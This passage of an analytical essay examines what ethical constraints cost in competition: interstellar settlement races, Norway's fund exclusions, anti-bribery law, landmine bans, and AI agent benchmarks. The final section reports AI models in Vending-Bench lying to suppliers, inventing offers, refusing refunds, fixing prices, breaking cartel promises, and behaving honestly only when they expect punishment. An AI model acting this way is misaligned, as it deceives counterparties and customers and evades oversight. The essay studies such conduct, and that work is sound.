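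The dispute is about whether there is a practical maximum speed that both sides can reach. Sandberg expects there is, because near the speed of light, hitting a grain of dust causes an explosion and the thin gas between the stars strikes the craft as a beam of radiation. He estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, and a thin cylinder of the same length at about 99.995%. Heavier shielding would allow higher speeds, but radiation and drag would eventually limit any design.

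Sandberg concludes that reaching even a very high limit on speed would use very few resources compared with the space that settlers can reach. The volume they have to harvest grows in proportion to the energy they need, so its radius grows only with the cube root of that energy. In his most extreme case, each probe carries about 100 million times as much energy as one travelling at 86.6% of the speed of light, but the harvesting region is only 464 times as wide.

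Braking could take more resources. With a perfect engine that turns mass entirely into light, a probe travelling at 99.5% of light speed has to weigh about 20 times as much as its payload to stop. With a fusion engine, Sandberg's formula gives a mass ratio of more than 60,000 even at 86.6% of light speed. This affects both sides equally if they have the same technology. Probes on very long journeys also need less braking because the expansion of the universe slows them.

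### Fewer stops

Hanson's wildfire scenario also needs many generations of settlers, since selection has little effect if settlement takes only a few stages. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy, as *Relativistic Colonization* explains. This takes only two stages, so the settlers' values would have few opportunities to drift towards those of locusts.

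Sandberg notes that the 2013 plan wasn't designed for speed, and competition might favour more stops. A probe launched at half the speed of light can travel 86% further if it refuels every billion years, because the expansion of the universe otherwise slows it down. Refuelling that often still involves far fewer generations than hopping from star to star.

A participant in the discussion with Wei Dai who had spent time studying the question further objected that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of all resources the race would consume. Even if settlers used most of the starlight their stars gave off during the race, this could be less than a millionth of the total. The participant had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but now put the probability at about 30% and considered the question wide open.

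### Two players and two galaxies

Wei Dai conceded that his argument about speed wasn't conclusive and suggested that a civilisation might instead gain by sending more ships, including warships. Sandberg makes a similar exception for cases where both sides have reached the maximum speed. Extra probes then work like lottery tickets, and a race to send more of them can use up any amount of resources.

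To show how this might happen, Wei Dai proposed a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of its half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

If A burns slightly more, it loses that amount and gains b / (a + b)² times as much of the second galaxy. A therefore stops when (a + b)² = b. B faces the same choice, so each burns 0.25, half of what it owns. They then divide the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, they would have finished with almost 1 each.

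Wei Dai's players have no moral constraints, but it is easy to add one. Suppose A refuses to burn more than a certain amount, perhaps because it won't destroy inhabited systems, and B knows this. B then burns √a − a, the amount that leaves it best off.

| Most that A will burn | B burns | A ends with | B ends with | A's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
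| 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.716 | 0.968 | 42.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 31% |
| 0 | Almost nothing | 0.5 | About 1.5 | 25% |

With a limit of 0.1, A loses less than 5% in absolute terms, because both sides waste less. Its influence relative to B falls further, from 1:1 to 0.74:1. A civilisation that only wants room for many good lives may hardly mind, but one that has to keep B in check should worry more. If A burns nothing, B can take the whole second galaxy with very little effort.

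The result also depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the two players compete for 1,000 galaxies instead of one. Without scruples, each would burn its entire half galaxy and win 500, so the race would destroy only 0.1% of the total. But if A still refuses to burn more than 0.1 galaxies, B burns 0.5 galaxies and wins five sixths of the new ones, and A's share falls to about 17%.

This supports Shulman's advice for anyone who cares only about the total. When the prize is large, they lose far more by refusing to burn a small starting stake than by burning it. But anyone with a strict rule against burning what they start with loses more by following it as the prize grows. The model may exaggerate this loss, since it assumes that more ships always win more territory. If one probe at maximum speed is enough to claim a galaxy, A could compete with a much smaller budget.

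When extra resources can still make probes faster, the richer side has the advantage. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place, and the one with more resources sends slightly faster probes to every destination, so the other gets nothing. A constrained majority that pools its resources could therefore shut out a small rival, unless the rival launches in secret.

### Holding on to what they claim

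Shulman's settlers also need to keep their galaxies after they stop racing. If attackers have the advantage, the settlers can't turn to happy lives at all without risking conquest, and may have to spend most of their resources on weapons for as long as a threat remains.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, because distances are huge and travel takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small fraction of what it contains. On that estimate, the commenter said, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the value of the future on average. But the commenter added that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. Carlsmith has often met people who are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence surprises him.

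The 20% is an average over two very different outcomes. Constrained settlers keep nearly everything they claim if defence has the advantage, but may lose nearly everything if it doesn't. Approximate strategy-stealing would require a guarantee that they keep 80% of their share, and an 80% chance of keeping their share doesn't provide that.

Hanson also assumes that conquering a settled oasis uses up more resources than it gains. He adds that long-distance weapons might take few resources, but would probably destroy an oasis rather than capture it. Sandberg thinks defenders could deter invasion by threatening to burn their own resources, which would leave an invader with a loss. This threat works against an invader who wants to use the resources, but it may not deter locusts who are happy to see them burn.

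A destructive chain reaction would be harder to defend against. The commenter put the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay at about 40%, but treated it separately from conquest because nobody would gain resources by triggering it. Even a civilisation with excellent defences against invasion would need to police everyone who could cause such a disaster.

### Launching before deciding

Waiting before launch has very different consequences from waiting afterward. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warned that a race to send probes early could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage and make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

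Suppose two civilisations 10 light-years apart can both travel at almost the speed of light. If one launches t years after the other, the share of distant space that it reaches first is about

(1 − t/10) / 2

A side that launches its probes one year after its rival gets 45% of the destinations, and a five-year delay leaves it with 25%. If it waits ten years, its rival's probes arrive before its own have left. If both sides start from the same planet, the later side gets no destinations, however short the delay, unless its probes are faster.

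Better technology can make waiting worthwhile. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed increase of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. In another of his examples, a weaker group wins by collecting nearby resources first. Its rival travels 200 light-years at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years if it left at once, but only 214 if it harvests nearby stars first. The rival could have done the same, so the example shows the disadvantage of leaving hastily more than an advantage of being weak.

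Shulman's probes can carry instructions to obey later orders, so a civilisation can launch them early to claim galaxies and decide afterwards what to do with them. This is the flexible influence that Christiano's assumption is about. However, the civilisation has to trust the probes to obey, and it can't postpone deciding whether settling a galaxy is permissible.

The race itself also needs rules early. Hanson argues that the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and enough settlers with different values have left at high speed, nobody behind them can reward or punish them effectively. Sandberg expects little waste from the race for speed, but warns that bad rules, or none, could lead to major waste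 after distant settlements lose contact. If everyone agrees on rules before the first launch, the time they spend deliberating gives nobody a head start.

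## What ethical rules have cost investors, firms and armies

Investors, companies and armies have all followed rules that forbade something profitable while their rivals could still do it. Researchers have estimated the losses from a few of these rules. None of the cases was a contest for the long-run future, but the estimates show how large payoff gaps have been in practice.

### Shares a fund may not buy

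Norway invests its oil income in the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest state-owned fund. Under ethical guidelines that parliament supports, the fund avoids some companies for their products, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, and others for their conduct, such as severely damaging the environment. Other investors can still buy shares in these companies.

Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, published its latest estimate of the cost in February 2026. The estimate compares the share index the fund follows with the same index without ethical exclusions.

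| Reason for exclusion | Effect on total return since 2006 | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| What the company makes | −3.51 percentage points | −0.04 |
| How the company behaves | +1.10 | +0.01 |
| All exclusions | −2.42 | −0.03 |

Most of the loss comes from avoiding weapons manufacturers, and some from avoiding tobacco companies. Avoiding companies that severely damage the environment raised returns.

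The 2.42-point total is a percentage of what the shares were worth in 2006, and they have multiplied in value since. A shortfall of 0.03 points a year for 20 years leaves an investor only about 0.6% poorer. The total tends to grow as share prices rise, even if the yearly cost stays the same. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported a loss of 1.1 points for 2006 to 2016, and Arab News' *Norway’s $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations* reported one of 1.6 points for 2006 to 2017.

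This loss compounds because the exclusions lower the return every year. But at 0.03 percentage points a year, the fund's odds against an otherwise identical investor would take more than 2,000 years to halve.

Economists disagree about why avoiding tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares lowers an investor's returns. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk argued in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that when many institutions avoid these companies, their shares become cheaper and earn higher returns. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found that the extra return disappears after adjusting for the companies' high profitability and cautious investment. If they are right, an ethical investor can get most of the same return from permitted companies with those two features, which would make those companies near-substitutes for the forbidden ones.

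The fund's managers also sell shares for purely financial reasons when they think a company's conduct makes it a bad investment. They have made 633 such decisions since 2012, which together raised the return on shares by about 0.01 percentage points a year. This fits the finding that avoiding badly behaved companies has slightly raised returns, though one period of good results could be luck.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The fund managers calculated it themselves, and it covers a period that ended with a boom in arms shares after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also leaves out any reaction from governments whose companies the fund rejects.

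### When the largest companies are at stake

In 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were used in Gaza and the occupied West Bank. The US State Department objected. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told the Financial Times that the Council on Ethics, the independent body that recommended exclusions, would soon examine Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government. Euro2day's *Η Νορβηγία βάζει στην άκρη την ηθική για τις μπίζνες* reported his remarks.

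On 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament voted to suspend new recommendations to exclude companies from the country's sovereign wealth fund and told the government to keep the fund broadly diversified, IPE reported. The Ministry of Finance announced temporary rules in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) that stop the central bank from excluding any more companies on ethical grounds. The bank can still talk to companies, vote as a shareholder and sell shares for financial reasons.

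Stoltenberg argued that selling even one of the seven largest American technology companies would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad index fund, because together they made up more than 15% of its shares. The fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending.

This case is very different from earlier exclusions. Suppose seven companies make up 15% of a portfolio and grow 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest. An investor who excludes them earns 1.5 points a year less, 50 times the fund's measured loss. If they grow 10 points a year more slowly, he earns 1.5 points more. He may lose nothing on average, but he takes much more risk.

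The gamble is worse when returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few companies produce most of the gains. Hendrik Bessembinder found in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) that the best 4% of listed American companies accounted for the US stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills since 1926. The Norwegian fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, so it can replace almost any one of them, though the largest few would be hard to replace.

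Some opposition politicians suspect that the suspension was really meant to avoid angering President Trump, since more than half of the fund's assets are American. The Norwegian government denies this, according to Portfolio's *Mibe fektethet a világ legnagyobb állami alapja, és mibe nem?* (2026). But the government acknowledged in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* that others might see the fund as an expression of Norway's foreign policy and react accordingly. A comparison of share indices can't measure the cost of such a reaction.

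The suspension continued through 2026. In February, the central bank's governor said the fund faced conflicting expectations at home and abroad (Reuters, *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, 2026). The Council on Ethics still assesses companies, but its report *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* says it no longer publishes the assessments. By October, the assessments had led to no divestments, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

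Secrecy also affects other investors. Portfolio cites an expert at a Norwegian environmental group who says many investors, including Danish pension funds, rely on the Norwegian decisions when choosing which companies to exclude. Without the published reasons, they would have to investigate more companies themselves.

In October 2026, a government committee proposed that the central bank should normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails. The Council would still assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. The committee also wants to let the fund buy shares in nuclear weapons producers in allied nuclear states, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2026). This would remove part of the most expensive restriction, the one on weapons manufacturers. The reasons for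 exclusions would remain public.

According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the proposals would also let economic considerations override ethical ones. The fund's rules would then resemble a threshold constraint, which stops applying when obeying it becomes too expensive. The government expects to present its own proposals in spring 2027.

### Companies that may not bribe

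In 1977, the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025) calls this the first attempt by any country to criminalise bribery outside its borders. For about two decades, American companies competed against foreign rivals that could often bribe legally. Germany even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999.

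James Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, compared American business in countries where bribery was common with American business elsewhere. All four of his indicators, including direct investment and aircraft exports, fell sharply in bribe-prone countries after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without making bribery much less important.

Oil prices and foreign debt disrupted many poorer economies in the same years and could explain part of the fall. Enforcement was also rare at first. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000. Companies may have obeyed the law anyway, but it is surprising that such a lightly enforced ban had such a large effect.

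By contrast, Shang-Jin Wei found in *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?* (2000) that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did, even though most of those investors had faced no comparable law.

Even if Hines is right about corrupt countries, a company's total loss depends on what it does with the money it would have invested there. Suppose a company earns 10% of its profits in such countries and loses half of that business by refusing to bribe. If it can move the capital elsewhere and earn 80% as much, its total profits fall by only 1%. Investing elsewhere is then a near-substitute for bribery, unless honest companies all crowd into the same few markets. The loss is one-time if the new markets grow as fast as the ones the company left, but compounds if they grow more slowly.

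### What a ban does to share prices

Stefan Zeume studied a later law in *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017). The UK Bribery Act of 2010 made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery, which raised the cost of doing business in corrupt countries. The share prices of British companies that did more business in such countries fell when the law passed. These companies later expanded less in corrupt regions than similar companies from continental Europe.

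This design avoids one problem in Hines's study, because share prices react within days, so slower economic changes have less time to interfere. But the price fall combines several costs. Investors may expect a company to lose contracts, spend more on lawyers and training, or pay fines for bribes that its employees still offer, and only the lost contracts measure the advantage of bribing over competing honestly.

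A share price also can't show whether a loss compounds. If a company's value falls by 2%, investors may expect profits to be 2% lower every year, or much lower for a short time. They may also have misjudged the effect of a new law.

The companies Zeume studied had a partial substitute, since they could still sell elsewhere or compete on price and quality. Their fall in value suggests that investors thought these alternatives were worth less than the business the companies might lose. Because the companies also expanded more slowly, the loss could compound if the markets they avoided kept growing unusually fast.

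### Bribery and growth in Uganda

Raymond Fisman and Jakob Svensson seem to show that bribery hurts the companies that pay. In *Are Corruption and Taxation Really Harmful to Growth?* (2007), they used a survey of Ugandan firms that included estimates of their bribes. Firms that paid an extra 1% of their sales in bribes grew about three percentage points a year more slowly. An equal increase in taxes had about a third of that effect.

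If two firms of equal size would both grow at 10% a year, but paying bribes cuts one firm's growth to 7%, that firm will be about a quarter smaller than the other after ten years. Refusing to bribe might then be profitable, with a gain that compounds.

But Fisman and Svensson used the average bribes in each industry and location, partly because successful firms may attract greedier officials. Their result therefore mostly compares places where officials demand more with places where they demand less, rather than a firm that refuses with a competitor next door that pays. A city might grow faster without bribery even though any single firm that refused would lose its licence.

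Svensson found in *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (2003) that firms paid smaller bribes when their capital had more profitable alternative uses, apparently because they could more credibly refuse. A good substitute therefore helps even a firm that stays, since officials know it can leave.

### Binding rivals, and then pausing

American business groups lobbied against the bribery law through much of the 1980s. When repeal failed, they pressed the government to get other countries to adopt similar rules. Rich countries signed an anti-bribery convention in 1997, and the United States amended its law the next year to let prosecutors charge more foreign companies, often on the basis of modest links to the country. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* describes a rapid expansion of enforcement after 2000.

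This strategy reduces honest companies' disadvantage by making bribery less profitable for everyone. Many of the largest American penalties have gone to foreign companies, including Siemens and Airbus. Companies may also gain trust by proving they don't bribe, but the campaign for common rules suggests American business groups didn't think trust was enough.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new investigations and a review of existing ones. He argued in the order that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage because their competitors could use practices common abroad. He also connected the issue to national security, since American companies compete for critical minerals and deep-water ports.

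The law has not changed, but the Justice Department resumed enforcing it under new guidelines in June 2025. Prosecutors now give priority to bribery that involves criminal cartels, threatens national security or deprives American companies of a fair chance to compete. They are supposed to put less effort into routine business practices.

Hines's findings support the claim that a ban on only one country's companies can be expensive. They offer less support for the pause, because by 2025 many foreign competitors faced bribery laws at home, and American prosecutors could charge others directly. If weaker enforcement lets foreign companies bribe more freely, honest American companies could lose business. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, which may limit this effect.

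Neither side has a good measurement of the gap after 2025. Few companies will have changed their policies immediately, since prosecutors can bring charges years later and another administration could enforce the law more strictly.

### Armies without landmines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or comes near. Armies use these mines to slow attacking infantry and to stop engineers from clearing anti-tank mines. The treaty still permits anti-tank mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control.

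The United States didn't sign, but in 1998 it said it would join by 2006 if it had found suitable alternatives. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) that new technology could replace some of the American mines by 2006, but not all of them. Later technology might do what the mines did for the army and so eliminate the need for them.

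One substitute for ordinary mines combines sensors with an operator who decides whether to fire. This protects civilians better, but someone has to keep watch. If one operator can cover 500 metres and the army needs three shifts a day, a 100-kilometre front requires 600 operators, whereas ordinary mines need none once they are laid. Better sensors or drones could reduce the number of operators.

The committee was assessing future systems, some of which existed only as designs, and it compared what the weapons could do rather than how they would affect the outcome of a war. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reviewed 26 conflicts and found that mines usually had little or no effect on the outcome, even when armies used them on a massive scale. But armies had often laid the mines badly, so a well-planned minefield might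 have a larger effect.

In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased greatly, and that their forces needed the freedom to use new weapons to defend the region. Finland announced the same plan in April, citing the danger from Russia, although Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said Finland faced no immediate military threat. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

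The five governments evidently thought the permitted alternatives weren't good enough. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, where dense minefields helped stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. But those minefields also contained anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones attacked the soldiers trying to clear them, so it is hard to say how much the banned mines contributed.

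Governments may withdraw partly to show Russia that they are serious about defence or to reassure their own voters, so a withdrawal doesn't measure military value. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay in the treaty.

A country that gives up mines has a recurring peacetime expense for sensors, soldiers or other defences. This expense compounds only if the money would otherwise have increased the country's growth. In war, the loss could be sudden and permanent if an attacker breaks through a line that mines would have held. Finland's reversal also cost money, because it had destroyed about a million mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012.

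The ban on chemical weapons has lasted longer among major armies. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that modern armies gave them up mainly because conventional weapons worked better for mobile warfare. Troops can protect themselves against gas, and using it hampers the attacker's own advance. If he is right, these armies had a substitute at least as good as the forbidden weapon and lost little by obeying the ban. Others put more weight on the moral taboo, which may explain why some armies obeyed the ban even when gas might have helped them.

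### Which rules survive

These cases probably understate how much ethical rules generally disadvantage those who follow them. Governments often refuse to adopt rules that would put them at too great a disadvantage, and researchers can't measure the effect of obeying a rule that nobody adopted. The United States promised to join the landmine ban if it found a substitute, so its joining would have been evidence that the gap between landmines and their substitutes was already small.

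Suppose governments consider 100 rules that would reduce their payoffs by 10% on average, with the reductions following an exponential distribution. If they reject every rule that would reduce payoffs by more than 10%, about 63 remain, with an average reduction of 4.2%. Someone who studied only those 63 would underestimate the average reduction for all 100 by more than half.

Governments can also abandon a rule after conditions change. The Norwegian estimate of 0.03 points a year covers past exclusions, not the technology companies that the fund might have had to sell. The five countries near Russia kept their landmine ban while an invasion seemed unlikely and dropped it when the danger grew. In both cases, the losses the rule had caused were a poor guide to those it might cause later.

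The most valuable forbidden acts may therefore be missing from the historical evidence. For example, no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them, so a study of the countries that did join couldn't show what a nuclear power would lose by disarming while its rivals kept their weapons.

Selection can also exaggerate costs. Economists are more likely to study a law that businesses complain about than one they follow without noticing. Governments may drop a rule because they overestimate its cost, or because one influential group bears most of it. Companies that do well without bribes rarely have a reason to lobby over bribery laws.

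Some expensive rules do last. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. Britain continued even though its sugar colonies lost business to rivals that still imported slaves. As the leading industrial and naval power, it could afford a loss that might have ruined a weaker country.

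## What rule-bound AI agents lose in simulated competition

Researchers can run the same simulated contest between AI agents many times and record what the agents earn and how they behave, whereas they can't rerun nineteenth-century Britain without its campaign against the slave trade. Most experiments with AI agents compare different models, not one model with and without a rule, so they give only indirect estimates of the payoff gap.

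An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). Agents score points for achieving goals, and labels mark scenes that involve harm, deception or the pursuit of power. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving well, but they could steer agents towards less harmful choices without making them incompetent. The games are scripted and have no rival agents, so an agent that refuses to betray another character may miss some points, but no competitor gains them.

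Many later tests put the agent in charge of a business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a supermarket and a vending machine, and notes that agents are judged mainly by the money they accumulate. To find out how an agent made its money, researchers usually have to read what it wrote during the simulation.

### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings, then measured how the models' success and conduct had changed.

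| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models misbehaved in these ways even when they had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

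If the gains are proportional, a model without the extra training sells 5.9% less than one with it, and falls short by 4.7% in votes and 7.0% in engagement. Even a small gap can compound. If honest sellers earned 5.9% less on everything they reinvested, their odds would fall by a third by the time their rivals' resources had grown a thousandfold.

However, these figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't isolate the effect of lying. Training may also have taught the models harmless skills, such as writing more clearly, in which case honesty is less of a disadvantage than the figures suggest. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of models that they reward for winning but penalise for lying. The gains also measure only the audience's immediate response, not whether deceived customers come back.

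The rise in deception is larger than the competitive gain in all three settings, but the percentages are relative to different starting rates. If 2% of posts contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6% would raise that share to about 6%. If 20% of advertisements were deceptive, a rise of 14% would raise that share to about 23%. The two increases would be similar in percentage points, although one relative rise is 13 times the other.

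In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe three experiments with 76,977 real participants. Nineteen language models argued about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different prompts by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

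Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains in persuasiveness to the models' ability to find and use large amounts of information quickly, and their results don't show that the false claims caused the gains. Suppose one model makes ten claims, one of them false, and another makes 30, six of them false. The second is less accurate but makes 24 true claims instead of nine, so it might keep most of its advantage without the false ones.

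Thomas Costello and colleagues came closer to testing such a rule in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. When they told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. Requiring accuracy therefore seems to be a large handicap for someone arguing for a falsehood. It may be a much smaller one when the facts are on the speaker's side. But the model had no dishonest opponent, so the experiment didn't test how an accurate speaker would do against one.

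### One vending machine

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Early models often failed for reasons unrelated to ethics. In its shortest run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine. It wrote that the business had closed and later sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees.

The newer version, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and a simulated year to make money. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in businesses, tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. It doesn't forbid lying, but some models keep to the truth anyway.

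The table shows average balances and the conduct that Andon Labs and press reports describe. Its main source is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes the Claude models and xAI makes Grok.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
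| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented suppliers' offers, ignored refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The best result comes from Astra, which never lied, so there is a permissible strategy at least as good as any that the models that lied have found. But Astra might have done better by lying. If it could have made $17,000 that way, not lying cost it about 9%. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol is also small compared with the variation between runs. Computing fees for a year of work are $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, and subtracting them reduces the lead from about $1,100 to about $400.

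One of Opus 5.5's lies shows how much a forbidden act can be worth. Opus was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. If the soda sells for $2.50, the lie raises the profit on each can from $1.15 to $1.50, and an honest model that stays with its old supplier earns 23% less. If the honest model can find a supplier who charges $1.05, it earns only 3% less. It is also allowed to ask for $1.00, since asking for a low price isn't a lie.

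Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Models often misremember prices, so fewer would probably count as honest under a stricter standard that also forbade careless errors.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception that testers had seen in recent Claude models, though it still fixed prices. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, but honesty may not be the reason. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it could do, which has no obvious connection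 with honesty. Anthropic also found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several other tests of agents, such as resisting hidden instructions.

Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Andon Labs lists the higher prices among Opus 4.8's failures of skill, but Opus 4.7 sometimes invented competing offers in negotiations, so part of the difference may be due to honesty. The experiment can't show how large that part is.

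Even the best models play far from perfectly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's balance. A model that loses most of its potential income through poor planning can gain more by planning better than by lying. What a model loses by following a rule may become easier to see, and could be larger, once both sides use nearly all their other opportunities.

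### Several machines in one place

In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version, each model runs its own machine at the same location. An honest model can face rivals that cheat, and the payoff gap has to be measured in that contest.

GPT-5.5 is the best example of an honest model that won. It made more money than Opus 4.7 in the arena, even though it refunded every customer with a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none. However, it took part in some price cartels in those games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five later games in which GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices. Claude Fable 5, the only model that proposed such deals, finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Five games is a small sample, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been better at running the business.

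An agent that refuses to fix prices may lose little, because the other parties to a price-fixing agreement can break it. Inc. Russia reported that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the machines' operators $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine. If three sellers keep to $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. A seller who charges $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60. GPT-5.6 Sol had to break a promise to do this, but a model that had refused the agreement could have charged the same price without breaking one. Its advantage would last only until the others responded. If a price war then brought the price down to $1.60, each seller would make $3 a day, much less than in the cartel. But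 all three would lose the same amount, so the honest seller's odds against its rivals would stay the same, and customers would save what the sellers lost.

Competition seems to transfer a good deal of money to customers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four arena games, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Their combined total was 22% lower than the sum of their averages from running machines alone. All three models lied to suppliers, so these games can't show how an honest competitor would have done. GPT-6 Astra, the honest model with the best solo score, didn't play in them.

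Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. This change may not explain Opus 5.5's weaker results, because Opus 5.5 also earned 17% less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone and had nobody to collude with.

Lies to other sellers can be profitable too. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. An honest model could keep quiet about its cheap supplier, which might be nearly as profitable if most competitors wouldn't have found a good one on their own.

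The arena has almost no enforcement. In the July games, the models could complain to a simulated management, which accepted every complaint and never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for matching a price cut that Sol had started. The models knew they were writing to other AIs, but human aliases hid which model each one was. An honest model therefore couldn't carry over a good reputation from earlier games, which limits the advantage that Gauthier expected recognisably honest people to have.

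Good conduct in these games may also depend on temporary circumstances. When Opus 4.8 declined to cheat, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that behaves well only because it expects punishment has no side constraint against cheating, and it may cheat when nobody is watching.

Models often suspect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, so the rule-breaking rivals in these experiments still observe some limits. A rival with no limits might do better against an honest model than any of them has.

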